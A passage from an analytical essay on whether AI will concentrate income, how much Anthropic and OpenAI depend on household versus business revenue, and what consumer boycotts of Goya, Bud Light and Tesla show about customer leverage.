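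He may well be right about the endpoint, but income would become more concentrated even if he is. If capital's share stopped at 70%, the lower 80%'s share of income would still fall to 26% in the middle column above. His objection is stronger against the proposed remedy. As long as workers still use capital, a tax that discourages investment also lowers wages, so governments could end up redistributing money that workers would otherwise have earned.

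### Lower prices, human jobs and wider ownership

Competition could stop AI companies from keeping the gains. In E-Commerce Times' *Experts Warn AI Could Deepen Income Inequality*, Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology policy organisation in Washington, argues that AI developers will have to compete for business customers, which will limit their profits. Automation also lowers prices, so people can spend more on other things, which creates jobs.

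Lower prices would make ordinary households better off, but would do less to raise their share of spending. If everything costs half as much, a nurse and a billionaire can both buy twice as much, and the nurse's share stays the same. Atkinson's argument therefore depends on the new jobs, and on competition being as strong as he expects. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, modelled an AI supplier with market power that charges companies both for access and for use. The supplier sets prices so high that adopting AI is only just worthwhile. Companies still replace workers, but prices fall less and fewer new businesses open. Capping one of the two charges only leads the supplier to raise the other. The model assumes that AI profits go abroad, which is a poor description of national income in the United States but fits households that own no shares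 better, because they receive none of those profits directly.

Jobs that only people can do would help more. Atkinson lists undertakers, plumbers, nurses and kindergarten teachers. Trammell and Patel agree that the labour share could rise if the economy still needed labour for some important goods. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible if society reserves enough work for people, such as that of priests and judges. Restrepo is more doubtful that people will insist on human workers, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better artificial doctor because it wasn't human. A preference for human workers could protect some jobs, but how many depends on how much extra customers will pay.

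If more people owned shares, a falling labour share would concentrate income less. But 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, according to Trammell and Patel, and for years most people had no legal way to invest directly in the leading AI developers. Households also need savings to buy shares, and about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

### What the labour market shows so far

The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, predicts that companies will first stop hiring at entry level and then lay off more senior staff. There is some evidence of the first step. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After accounting for changes that affected whole companies, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed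 to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. Companies adjusted mostly by employing fewer young people, with little change in pay.

Other researchers found almost no effect on the labour market. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or hours, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 1%. A 2025 study of the whole American labour market by the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

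These findings are compatible. Young people in a few occupations earn a small part of all wages, so companies could stop hiring many of them without visibly changing the labour share. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used chatbots for help with parts of their jobs, so they are weak evidence about agents that complete a day's work alone. Companies can also take years to reorganise. E-Commerce Times cites a February 2026 study in which 90% of companies had yet to report measurable productivity gains from AI.

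The labour share for American businesses outside farming was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Much of the fall came in the 2000s, long before generative AI, so AI cannot explain all of it. But the fall undercuts the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the share has been remarkably stable for over a century, although the paper uses a different measure, a 60% share for the whole economy.

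So far, there is stronger evidence for AI increasing concentration through share prices than through lost wages. By late 2025 the richest 1% of Americans held 31.7% of the country's wealth, a record in the Federal Reserve's data, according to an accountancy specialist quoted in E-Commerce Times. He attributes much of the growth to shares that rose on AI investment. This fits a longer pattern. *Uneven growth*, a summary of research on automation, identifies capital income as an important cause of rising inequality at the top over four decades. Owners can gain as soon as investors expect AI to be profitable, while workers lose income only when companies replace them.

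### Whether people lose influence when the economy stops needing them

Kulveit and colleagues worry that consumers could lose both income and influence over what companies produce. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and these purchases steer production. Farmers grow coffee, for example, because people buy it. If AI did most of the work, human demand would guide less of what companies produce. Consumers might also let AI choose products for them, and could then lose influence without losing any money.

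In the most extreme case, people could struggle to buy necessities in a booming economy. AI companies would outbid them for land and energy, and producers would switch from goods people need to whatever AI operations require. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this, since companies that kept people in charge would lose to those that didn't.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, points out that somebody must own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income still goes to people. If they do earn wages, people can tax them, or the supply of AI can grow until those wages fall to the cost of running it. On this view the economy would still serve human demand, but only that of "a small fraction of" humans. This is a persuasive objection to the idea that everybody loses economic power, but it doesn't reassure the lower 80%, because only the owners'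 spending would matter.

*Also very rough response*, a reply by one of the paper's authors, argues that living on capital would make people more dependent on the state, which enforces property rights and collects taxes. The critic asked why, given that property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant answered that someone who loses their savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Unlike a dividend or a benefit, a wage gives people a fallback that nobody can confiscate once and for all.

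In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies using their profits to influence policy, but hardly any that slows the process. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight back, perhaps long before AI could do most jobs. The history of technology gives him good reason to expect conflict, but he doesn't show that the opposition would win. Strikes and boycotts work best while companies still need workers and customers, so people who waited until they had lost their incomes would have much less leverage.

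Drago's original *Intelligence Curse* essay, which he has since marked as out of date, compares AI to oil. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens gains from educating them and keeping them healthy, but one that lives on oil has less reason to do so. He argued that if governments drew their revenue from AI companies and companies drew theirs from AI, neither would gain much from investing in people. The current series applies the same reasoning to bargaining power, which citizens and workers have because powerful actors need them.

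Drago's examples show that outcomes vary widely. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109. Drago also counts Norway as a state that lives mainly on resources, and its citizens have done very well. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists he relies on, explain the differences by what rulers think they must do to stay in power, so rulers who fear their people may provide hospitals even if those people bring in no revenue.

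*Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens, 2013) reports recent research finding that resource wealth harms countries with weak institutions but not those with strong ones. In Wiens's own model, if a country hasn't limited its leaders' power before the money arrives, they have little reason to accept limits afterwards. For AI, this suggests that established democracies are in less danger than the comparison with oil implies, and that any further safeguards would be much easier to get before governments depend on AI revenue. Governments don't depend on it yet. In the United States, corporate taxes from all industries made up 6.5% of government revenue in 2022, according to Drago's figures.

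Trammell and Patel question whether power has to come from being useful. They suggest that people can also have power because they are able to cause destruction, which AI might make easier. A reader of the series *The Intelligence Curse* argued similarly on the forum LessWrong that AI able to do every job could also make weapons, so a stable society of unemployed people under a few owners is unlikely. If either argument is right, people could keep some power even if they were economically unnecessary, though a threat of violence is a poor replacement for a customer's freedom to leave.

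Drago predicts that companies might rely on people as consumers "for a short time", but that most businesses selling to the public would fade as their customers lost buying power. AI developers would survive by selling to other companies and to governments. The comparison with oil works better for companies than for states, because a company has no voters and can choose its customers. The prediction also implies that the public could lose its spending leverage over developers well before the labour share reached zero, if most of the developers' revenue already came from elsewhere.

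## Whose money AI developers depend on

Most of Anthropic's revenue, and about half of OpenAI's, already comes from businesses. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's five largest customers paid it more than all its subscribers combined, and some of those subscribers were companies too.

Anthropic had to disclose such details before it could sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so most of what outsiders know about its revenue comes from its executives' remarks.

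### Anthropic's subscribers and its large customers

Anthropic divides its revenue by how customers pay. The amounts for 2025 and the first half of 2026 appear in 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an analysis of the prospectus by a Chinese technology publication. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, has the totals for the first nine months of 2026, and subtracting the first half leaves the third quarter:

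| Period | Usage-based revenue | Subscriptions | Subscriptions' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $3.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 17% |
| January to June 2026 | $13.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 20% |
| July to September 2026 | $13.2 billion | $3.7 billion | 22% |

Subscriptions are growing slightly faster than usage-based revenue, but companies may account for that growth rather than households. Anthropic counts the Team and Enterprise plans that companies buy for their staff as subscriptions, along with the Pro and Max plans for individuals, and doesn't publish separate figures. Household revenue is therefore probably well below a fifth of the total. It could be a little higher than the subscription figures suggest, because individuals can also pay for usage beyond their plan's limit.

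Anthropic's revenue by customer size also limits how much could have come from households. Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together supplied 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%. Hardly any household spends $100,000 a year on AI, so households can't have supplied much more than 26%, and that figure also includes many small businesses. The average large customer paid about $2.2 million, as much as 9,000 people on a $20 monthly plan.

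Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. That is about $8.3 billion, compared with $6.9 billion from all subscriptions. Their share fell to 21% in the third quarter, so Anthropic is becoming less dependent on them as other businesses buy more.

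Customers also buy Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. 极客公园 puts these sales at 11% of revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. The cloud companies are mainly middlemen in these sales. A bank that already rents computers from Amazon, for example, can add Claude to the same bill. But the cloud companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it, which gives them other kinds of influence.

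Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of Anthropic's business customers can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. These customers meet both conditions for leverage because they can leave and Anthropic needs them. So far, business customers have mostly used their leverage to pay less. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August that business customers had started watching what they got for their money, and pointed to recent price cuts. Anthropic estimates that its own price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

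Anthropic counts the computing that free users consume as a sales and marketing cost. That category, which also includes advertising, staff and fees to partners, came to $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic leaves Pro and Max subscribers out of its main measure of customer retention and hasn't disclosed how many individuals pay. 极客公园 concludes that the company doesn't care much about individual users. Individuals' small share of revenue supports that conclusion better than the accounting, which is weak evidence because free use brings in no revenue and its cost has to be recorded under some category.

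### OpenAI's shift towards business customers

OpenAI used to depend mainly on consumers. In late 2024, its CFO, Friar, told Bloomberg that they supplied about 75% of its revenue. By the start of 2026, their share was about 60%. In April, Dresser (2026), OpenAI's revenue chief, wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that business customers supplied more than 40% of revenue and that she expected them to match consumers by the end of the year. In August, Friar told shareholders that business revenue had already overtaken consumer revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

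In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that businesses supplied more than half of the company's revenue, as 吕 (2026) reported in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*. A week later Friar, another OpenAI executive, described an even split, according to 21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). Households therefore supply about half of OpenAI's revenue, or slightly less.

The consumer share fell because business spending grew much faster than consumer spending, which also rose. Friar said that total revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, as business revenue doubled and consumer revenue rose 20%. These figures are consistent with business revenue rising from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion and consumer revenue from $4.2 billion to $5 billion. On that breakdown, businesses supplied only about 37% of revenue in the second quarter, less than Dresser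 had reported in April, so at least one of the executives gave imprecise figures.

Households now bring OpenAI more money than they did a year ago. By the logic of the supermarket game, they have therefore lost leverage over a practice they might object to only if it has become more valuable to the company. That is quite likely for anything business customers want, such as a more capable model or fewer restrictions on using it.

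### Why the two companies' figures are not comparable

OpenAI's executives divide revenue by type of customer, whereas Anthropic divides it by how customers pay. If a law firm buys chatbot accounts for its staff, the payment counts as business revenue at OpenAI and subscription revenue at Anthropic. Anthropic also sells individuals a plan for $20 a month, although 21世纪经济报道 describes it as having no consumer business.

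Anthropic and OpenAI also count cloud sales differently. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that when a customer buys $1 of AI use through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and treats the cloud company's part as a cost. OpenAI records only its own part, roughly 20 cents. Accounting rules allow both methods. Anthropic's method makes its total revenue look larger and its subscribers' share of that revenue look smaller.

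The way Anthropic records cloud sales could greatly affect the share of its revenue that comes from subscriptions. Its cloud sales came to about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026. If it had recorded only 20% of that, its revenue would have been $10 billion instead of $16.3 billion, and subscriptions would have supplied 32% instead of 20%. This probably overstates the difference, because Anthropic's terms with the cloud companies differ from OpenAI's. Even so, Anthropic would depend less on households than OpenAI does.

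### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta can pay for AI with money from their other businesses. In 2024, advertising supplied about three-quarters of revenue at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and about 98% at Meta, according to their annual reports. Someone who cancels a subscription to Gemini, Google's chatbot, costs Google little unless they also stop using its search engine, YouTube and perhaps their Android phone.

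xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is now part of Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, and Fried reports that the payments could reach $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic has committed a further $121 billion to Google's cloud, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. People who give up Grok or Gemini and subscribe to Claude will therefore still send some of their money to SpaceX and Google.

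### Who pays $20 a month

When a company charges a flat subscription price, each subscriber brings in the same revenue, whatever their income. A surgeon may spend ten times as much as a bus driver on holidays, but on a $20-a-month plan both pay $240 a year. A rich household might buy two or three subscriptions but has little reason to buy ten.

The lower 80%'s share of this revenue depends on how likely different households are to subscribe. Suppose that households in the top fifth are k times as likely to subscribe as the others. There are four times as many households in the lower 80%, so their share of flat-price revenue is 4 / (4 + k). The table also shows what that would mean for each developer's total revenue, taking households' share as 50% at OpenAI and at most 21% at Anthropic:

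| Top-fifth households are | Lower 80%'s share of flat-price revenue | Share of OpenAI's revenue | Share of Anthropic's revenue, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to subscribe | 80% | 40% | 17% |
| Twice as likely | 67% | 33% | 14% |
| Four times as likely | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Eight times as likely | 33% | 17% | 7% |

The average household in the top fifth probably spends about three times as much in total as the average household in the other four fifths. Revenue from flat-price subscriptions is therefore spread more evenly across households than total spending is, unless households in the top fifth are more than about three times as likely to subscribe as the rest.

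Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its subscribers' incomes. According to the Harvard card data that Lisa reported, 2.9% of Americans pay for AI. A group that small could fall entirely within the top fifth by income or include people from every income group. People who use AI for office work are more likely to pay for it and also tend to earn more, so the first row of the table is the least realistic.

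OpenAI's figures suggest that most of its subscribers are on cheap plans. Friar reported more than 100 million subscribers in November. Consumer revenue of about $5 billion a quarter works out at less than $17 a month per subscriber, even though some pay far more than $20.

Most of OpenAI's subscribers probably live outside the United States. If 2.9% of Americans, or about 10 million people, pay for AI, then even if the card data missed two-thirds of them, Americans would make up less than a third of OpenAI's subscribers. A shift of income towards rich Americans would therefore affect only part of OpenAI's household revenue. The effect would be larger if AI concentrated income in other countries too.

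### Expensive plans, usage charges and advertising

The most expensive plans make income differences matter again. Anthropic charges $100 or $200 a month for its Max plans, according to Sacra, so one person on the top plan pays as much as ten on the $20 basic plan. In a hypothetical group of 100 subscribers, 67 belong to the lower 80% by income and 33 to the top fifth. If everyone pays $20, the lower 80% supply 67% of the revenue. If eight subscribers from the top fifth and two from the lower 80% move to the $200 plan and nobody cancels, the lower 80% supply only 45%.

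Many people on expensive plans use them for work. Anthropic calls these customers "prosumers", and Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that some are among the 11,900 customers who bring in at least $100,000 a year. They may not be rich, but their work has to earn enough to cover the cost.

Usage charges have no upper limit. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan pay less than $75 a month for the average employee who doesn't use its programming tool, Claude Code. According to 极客公园, the top 5% of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much, which would be up to $1,500 a month. Few households could spend that much on AI, and the gap will probably widen as AI agents do longer tasks.

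Advertising favours buyers with money for a different reason. Suppose a cruise line makes $1,000 on each booking. If one in 200 high-income people who see its advert books a cruise, compared with one in 5,000 other people, each view is worth up to $5 for the first group and 20 cents for the second. A free chatbot can earn 25 times as much by showing the advert to the high-income group, even though neither group pays the developer. The difference would be smaller for toothpaste, which nearly everyone buys.

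OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. By August, The Next Web reports, its advertising revenue was approaching an annual run rate of $1 billion, about 2.5% of the company's total revenue. More than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, so this was less than $1 a year per user. Advertising has hardly changed whose money OpenAI depends on, but it could if advertising revenue per user approached that of search engines and social networks. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of adverts.

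### Household money that arrives through businesses

DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals, is one of the OpenAI customers that Dresser names. Its demand for AI is derived demand, because it depends partly on how many meals people order. If orders fall, DoorDash will have fewer customer questions to answer and less reason to pay for AI to answer them. Some of what households spend on meals therefore reaches OpenAI through DoorDash.

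Each household sends AI developers very little money through the businesses it buys from. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. If a delivery company spent 0.1% of its revenue on an AI developer, a household that ordered $1,000 of meals a year would be sending the developer $1. The household would have to give up $240,000 of meals a year to withhold as much as it could by cancelling a $20-a-month plan.

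Together, households matter far more. Americans spend more than $20 trillion a year, and 0.1% of that is over $20 billion, about what OpenAI's consumer business would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate. But households would find it hard to use this spending to pressure one developer, because the money goes through thousands of companies, many of which use several AI models.

Derived business demand follows total consumer spending, so richer households influence it more than they influence demand for flat-price subscriptions. The lower 80%'s share of it would shrink as spending became more concentrated. Some business demand hardly depends on households at all, such as purchases by defence contractors or by start-ups funded by investors. A fall in consumer spending could increase demand for AI at first, if companies used it to replace staff to cut costs.

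### What people contribute besides money

About eleven in twelve of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay nothing. Their conversations are useful to OpenAI, which can train its models on them unless users opt out. Free use also makes ChatGPT familiar. Dresser argues that employers find it easier to introduce because their staff already know how to use it.

Anthropic depends on individuals in much the same way. Programmers often try Claude themselves and then persuade their employers to buy it, which has allowed the company to manage with a small sales team. 极客公园 reports that Anthropic warns investors that rivals with stronger consumer products could win over the people who bring Claude into their companies. A programmer who cancels a $20 plan in protest could therefore cost Anthropic a contract worth millions. This gives programmers more leverage than their subscriptions suggest, but it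 does little for users who have no employer to persuade, such as retirees.

Having many users also helps a company raise money, because investors can hope that free users will later pay or attract advertisers. OpenAI reportedly wants staff to focus on short-term revenue instead of gaining more users, so it may now be putting less weight on this benefit (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026). When free users leave, the company also saves the cost of serving them, so its accounts may look better at first.

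### Investors and the cost of losing customers

OpenAI can lose some revenue without running out of money because investors already cover much of its spending. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion on revenue of just over $10 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Customers therefore covered slightly less than half of its roughly $21 billion in costs, and households alone covered about a quarter. Revenue covered an even smaller share in 2025, when OpenAI took in $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts discussed by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

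Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs, with an operating loss of $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. If a boycott ended all its subscription revenue, that cash could replace it, at the third-quarter rate, for almost nine years. Not all of the cash is spare, because Anthropic owes suppliers nearly $70 billion in the year from October 2026.

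Current customers still matter to a company that depends on investors, because investors pay for the revenue they expect later. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 25 times its annual revenue run rate of about $50 billion. If a million people canceled $20-a-month plans, the company would lose $240 million a year, and its value would fall by $6 billion if investors applied the same multiple. The drop might be much smaller if investors expected businesses to supply nearly all future growth, or much larger if they thought the cancellations would spread to employers.

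The loss also depends on whether the company has spare computing power. Anthropic reports that customers want more than it can supply. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than capacity booked years ahead. If subscribers leave during such a shortage, Anthropic can sell their capacity to businesses or rent less short-term capacity. It then loses less than the $20 a month each one paid, and might gain.

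Households would have the most leverage over Anthropic when business demand was weak, because the same cancellations would then hurt it far more. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure, much of which it must pay for whether or not customers use it. It told investors that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these obligations. If its computers were standing idle, nearly every dollar that subscribers withheld would come out of profit.

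## When boycotts change what companies do

Households still supply about half of OpenAI's revenue, so a large enough boycott would cost the company a significant amount of money. It is unclear whether OpenAI would change its conduct to win those customers back, and most of the evidence on how companies react to boycotts comes from firms that sell food, beer and cars.

Two professors at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management seem to disagree about whether boycotts work. Brayden King, who studies social movements, calls them "pretty effective as a mechanism to create social change" in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* Anna Tuchman, who studies marketing, says in Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) that the evidence would give her "a sense of relative calm" if she ran a company in the middle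 of a scandal. King counts how often companies give in, while Tuchman measures whether customers leave. Both can be right, because some companies give in after losing almost no sales, and others refuse even as many customers leave.

### Three cases with detailed sales data

Researchers have followed purchases closely in three recent American cases. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) examined Goya, a large Latin food brand. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (2024), by the same researchers, examined Bud Light beer. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many sales Tesla lost because of Elon Musk's politics.

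| Case | Data | Comparison | Change in sales | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goya, 2020 | Purchases by 33,486 households | Before and after, allowing for season, prices, holidays and the pandemic | 22% rise | Less than three weeks |
| Bud Light, 2023 | Purchases by a household panel | Republican and Democratic counties | 28% fall over three months | Still down about 30% in early 2024 |
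| Tesla, 2022 to 2025 | New registrations by county and month | More and less Democratic counties, before and after October 2022 | 40% to 45% below what it would have sold | Still growing after two and a half years |

### Goya's boycott and buycott

In July 2020 Goya's chief executive, Robert Unanue, praised President Trump at the White House. Many Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters answered with a buycott. The boycott got nearly all the attention. Of more than 1,500 news stories with Goya in the headline, only 18 mentioned the buycott.

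Goya's sales rose by 22% despite the boycott. In heavily Republican counties they rose by 56.4%, and about 17% of the people who bought Goya in the two weeks after the speech were first-time buyers. Most of these new customers soon stopped buying it. Latinos, the brand's most valuable customers, didn't cut their purchases. The boycott had some effect in heavily Democratic counties, where SciTechDaily reports a modest drop in sales that lasted up to eight weeks, longer than the buycott.

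Goya was a poor target partly because it had few customers. Only about 7% of American households bought its products regularly, so only they could boycott it, whereas anybody could join the buycott. In a town of 1,000 households, about 70 would be regular buyers. If a tenth of them stopped, seven new customers from the other 930 households could replace them. Boycotts of paid chatbots have the same weakness, since only a few percent of Americans pay for one. But Tuchman expects buycotts to work less well for expensive products, and a monthly subscription is a bigger commitment than a can of beans.

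Some of the 22% rise in sales may have had little to do with politics. Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023), in *Comment on “Frontiers”*, point out that Unanue announced a gift of a million cans of chickpeas on the same occasion. A fundraising page then collected $300,000 to buy Goya products for charity, and Trump and his daughter posed with the brand, which may have worked like a celebrity advertisement. These events would have raised sales even without a buycott, so the boycott could have been larger than the sales totals show.

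Bronnenberg and Dubé also doubt that sales were the right measure. The campaigners' most plausible aim was to get Unanue censured or dismissed, and one estimate put the negative publicity at $47 million. Less than six months later, Goya's board voted to censure him, a concession of sorts even though the company's sales had risen. But something else could have prompted the vote in that time, and Unanue still had the protection of running a private, family-owned business with no outside shareholders.

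### Bud Light's lost customers

In April 2023, Bud Light worked with the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney on a social media post. Its sales fell by 28% over the next three months, and fell further in Republican counties than in Democratic ones. No buycott made up for the loss, and Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) attributes this to a statement by the American chief executive of the brewer, Anheuser-Busch.

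Boycotters could easily switch to other beers. ABC News reported that in one week of May, sales of Coors Light were almost 23% higher than a year earlier and sales of Miller Lite were 21% higher. A former Anheuser-Busch executive told the network that every grocery store and bar usually stocked alternatives at about the same price.

The loss lasted partly because shops reacted to it. Hetzner (2023), in *Bud Light only has a few months*, reported a warning from another former executive that retailers would reassign their shelves in September, based on sales from the preceding months. A brand that had sold badly all summer would get less space, which would reduce its sales further. The three researchers found signs of this in their Harvard Business Review article. The sales decline in Democratic counties grew over time and came closer to the decline in Republican ones, probably because retailers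 and distributors had cut Bud Light's space. This meant that some drinkers who had never joined the boycott were also buying less of the beer.

Anheuser-Busch spent heavily on advertising to recover. MASB's *The Bud Light “Brand Divorce” Part 4* describes the company's February 2024 Super Bowl commercial as much more in the brand's traditional style, but sales volume in a two-week period around then was still down 30%. By July, Bud Light had fallen from first to third among American beers, according to Fortune's *Bud Light, the former king of beer sales* (2024).

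This complicates the supermarket game, in which managers concede to keep customers who would otherwise leave. Once customers have switched to another beer and stores have given it the shelf space, conceding recovers much less than the boycott cost. Suppose a boycott costs a brewer $500 million a year, and a full apology would recover $50 million of that. The brewer is then better off keeping a policy worth $100 million, even though its managers would never have adopted it if they had foreseen the boycott. A lasting loss therefore gives the boycotted brewer little reason to concede, though it strongly discourages other brewers from provoking a similar boycott.

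### Tesla and Elon Musk's politics

By mid-2025, Tesla's American sales were on course for a second year of decline. Musk's politics were one possible reason, but the company also had few new models, and several rivals were rapidly selling more electric cars. Gillingham and colleagues separated these causes by comparing places, reasoning that if Tesla's cars were simply getting old, Democrats and Republicans should lose interest at a similar rate.

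They dated the start of the effect to October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, and illustrated the results by comparing a hypothetical county where everybody votes Democratic with one where everybody votes Republican. Before that date, monthly Tesla registrations per 10,000 vehicles grew by 0.147 a month more in the Democratic county than in the Republican one. Afterwards, registrations grew by 0.048 a month less in the Democratic county. With this change of 0.195 a month, after 30 months the Democratic county was registering almost six fewer Teslas per 10,000 vehicles each month than it would have under the old trend.

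Nationally, this comes to 1.02 million lost sales by April 2025. Comparing Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties gives a second estimate of 1.26 million. Tesla would have sold 67% to 83% more cars without the effect, so it lost 40% to 45% of the sales it would otherwise have made. By early 2025 the loss had reached about 60%.

Those totals depend heavily on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. In the first method, three-quarters of the loss comes from assuming that Democrats' taste for Teslas would have kept growing at the same pace for another two and a half years. Under the assumption that it would have stopped growing in October 2022, the same calculation gives about 250,000 lost sales. The second method avoids this problem but attributes the gap between Tesla and its rivals to Musk, so if the rivals' newer cars happened to appeal more to Democrats,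 it counts those sales as a reaction to him. Tesla's sales trend in Democratic places clearly worsened after 2022, but the narrow range of estimates greatly understates the uncertainty about the size of the loss.

The researchers also had to assume that Republicans neither rewarded nor punished Tesla. A YouGov poll supports this assumption fairly well. Only 3% of people who had voted Republican in 2024 named Musk as a reason to own or consider a Tesla, and 7% named him as a reason not to. Among Democratic voters, 71% named him as at least part of their reason for avoiding Tesla. Adjusting for these answers changes the estimated loss by less than a tenth.

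Musk ran the company and his own conduct was driving customers away, but he did not change course as growing numbers of them left. After buying Twitter, he spent $300 million supporting Republicans in the 2024 election, then became the effective head of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. Many of the customers who left had joined no campaign and made no demand, so in Hirschman's terms this was mostly exit without voice.

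### What made the losses larger and longer

Gillingham and colleagues found that other electric and hybrid cars gained 0.98 sales for every sale Tesla lost. Bud Light drinkers could switch brands just as easily. Goya's customers often couldn't, because no other brand makes an equivalent of some Goya products, such as its Adobo seasoning.

Other people can also see what car someone drives or what beer they drink in a bar. Tuchman remarks that "no one knows what brand of beans your family buys", whereas some Tesla owners put stickers on their cars saying they bought them before they knew about Musk's views. *Corporate Political Positioning and Sales* (2023) offers more direct evidence, from a natural experiment, that visibility matters. After a brand took a political position, its sales rose in places that agreed with it, but only for conspicuous products. The researchers conclude that people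 were showing others what they believed. If buyers had only wanted to satisfy their own conscience, sales of inconspicuous products would have risen too.

Musk also offended Tesla's best customers. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to buy a Tesla, and in NBC polls the proportion of Democrats who viewed Musk negatively rose from 28% in 2021 to 92% in 2025. But a shared grievance isn't enough to make a boycott succeed. Of 300 leading grocery brands, Goya's customers were the most concentrated in Democratic areas, and the boycott against it still failed.

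Three cases that differ in at least three ways are too few to show which difference mattered most. The cases also differ in how often people buy the product. A household buys beans every few weeks out of habit but chooses a car once in several years, so a Tesla boycotter has to resist only one purchase. All three companies also get most of their revenue from consumers, whereas Anthropic does not, and OpenAI gets a smaller share from them each year.

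Organisers can sometimes create the substitute themselves. In 1955 Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began boycotting the city's segregated buses and continued for just over a year. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* recounts that people walked, cycled and shared cars, and Black taxi drivers lowered their fares. Despite this organisation, segregation on the buses ended only with a US Supreme Court ruling.

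Shank also takes Montgomery as a model in *AEI's Michael Shank in Waging Nonviolence on How 2025 Proved Boycotts Work*, which discusses the recent campaigns against Target and other large American retailers. He argues that refusing to buy isn't enough by itself and that shoppers need somewhere else to go. He mentions that spending rose at Costco, a rival chain, but this is weak evidence that the boycott of Target worked. Costco might have grown anyway, and shoppers might have left Target over prices or because they were short of money. Separating these causes would take the kind of comparison that researchers made for Goya and Tesla, and a fall in sales still wouldn't show that Target had done what its critics wanted.

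### Whether most boycotts reduce sales

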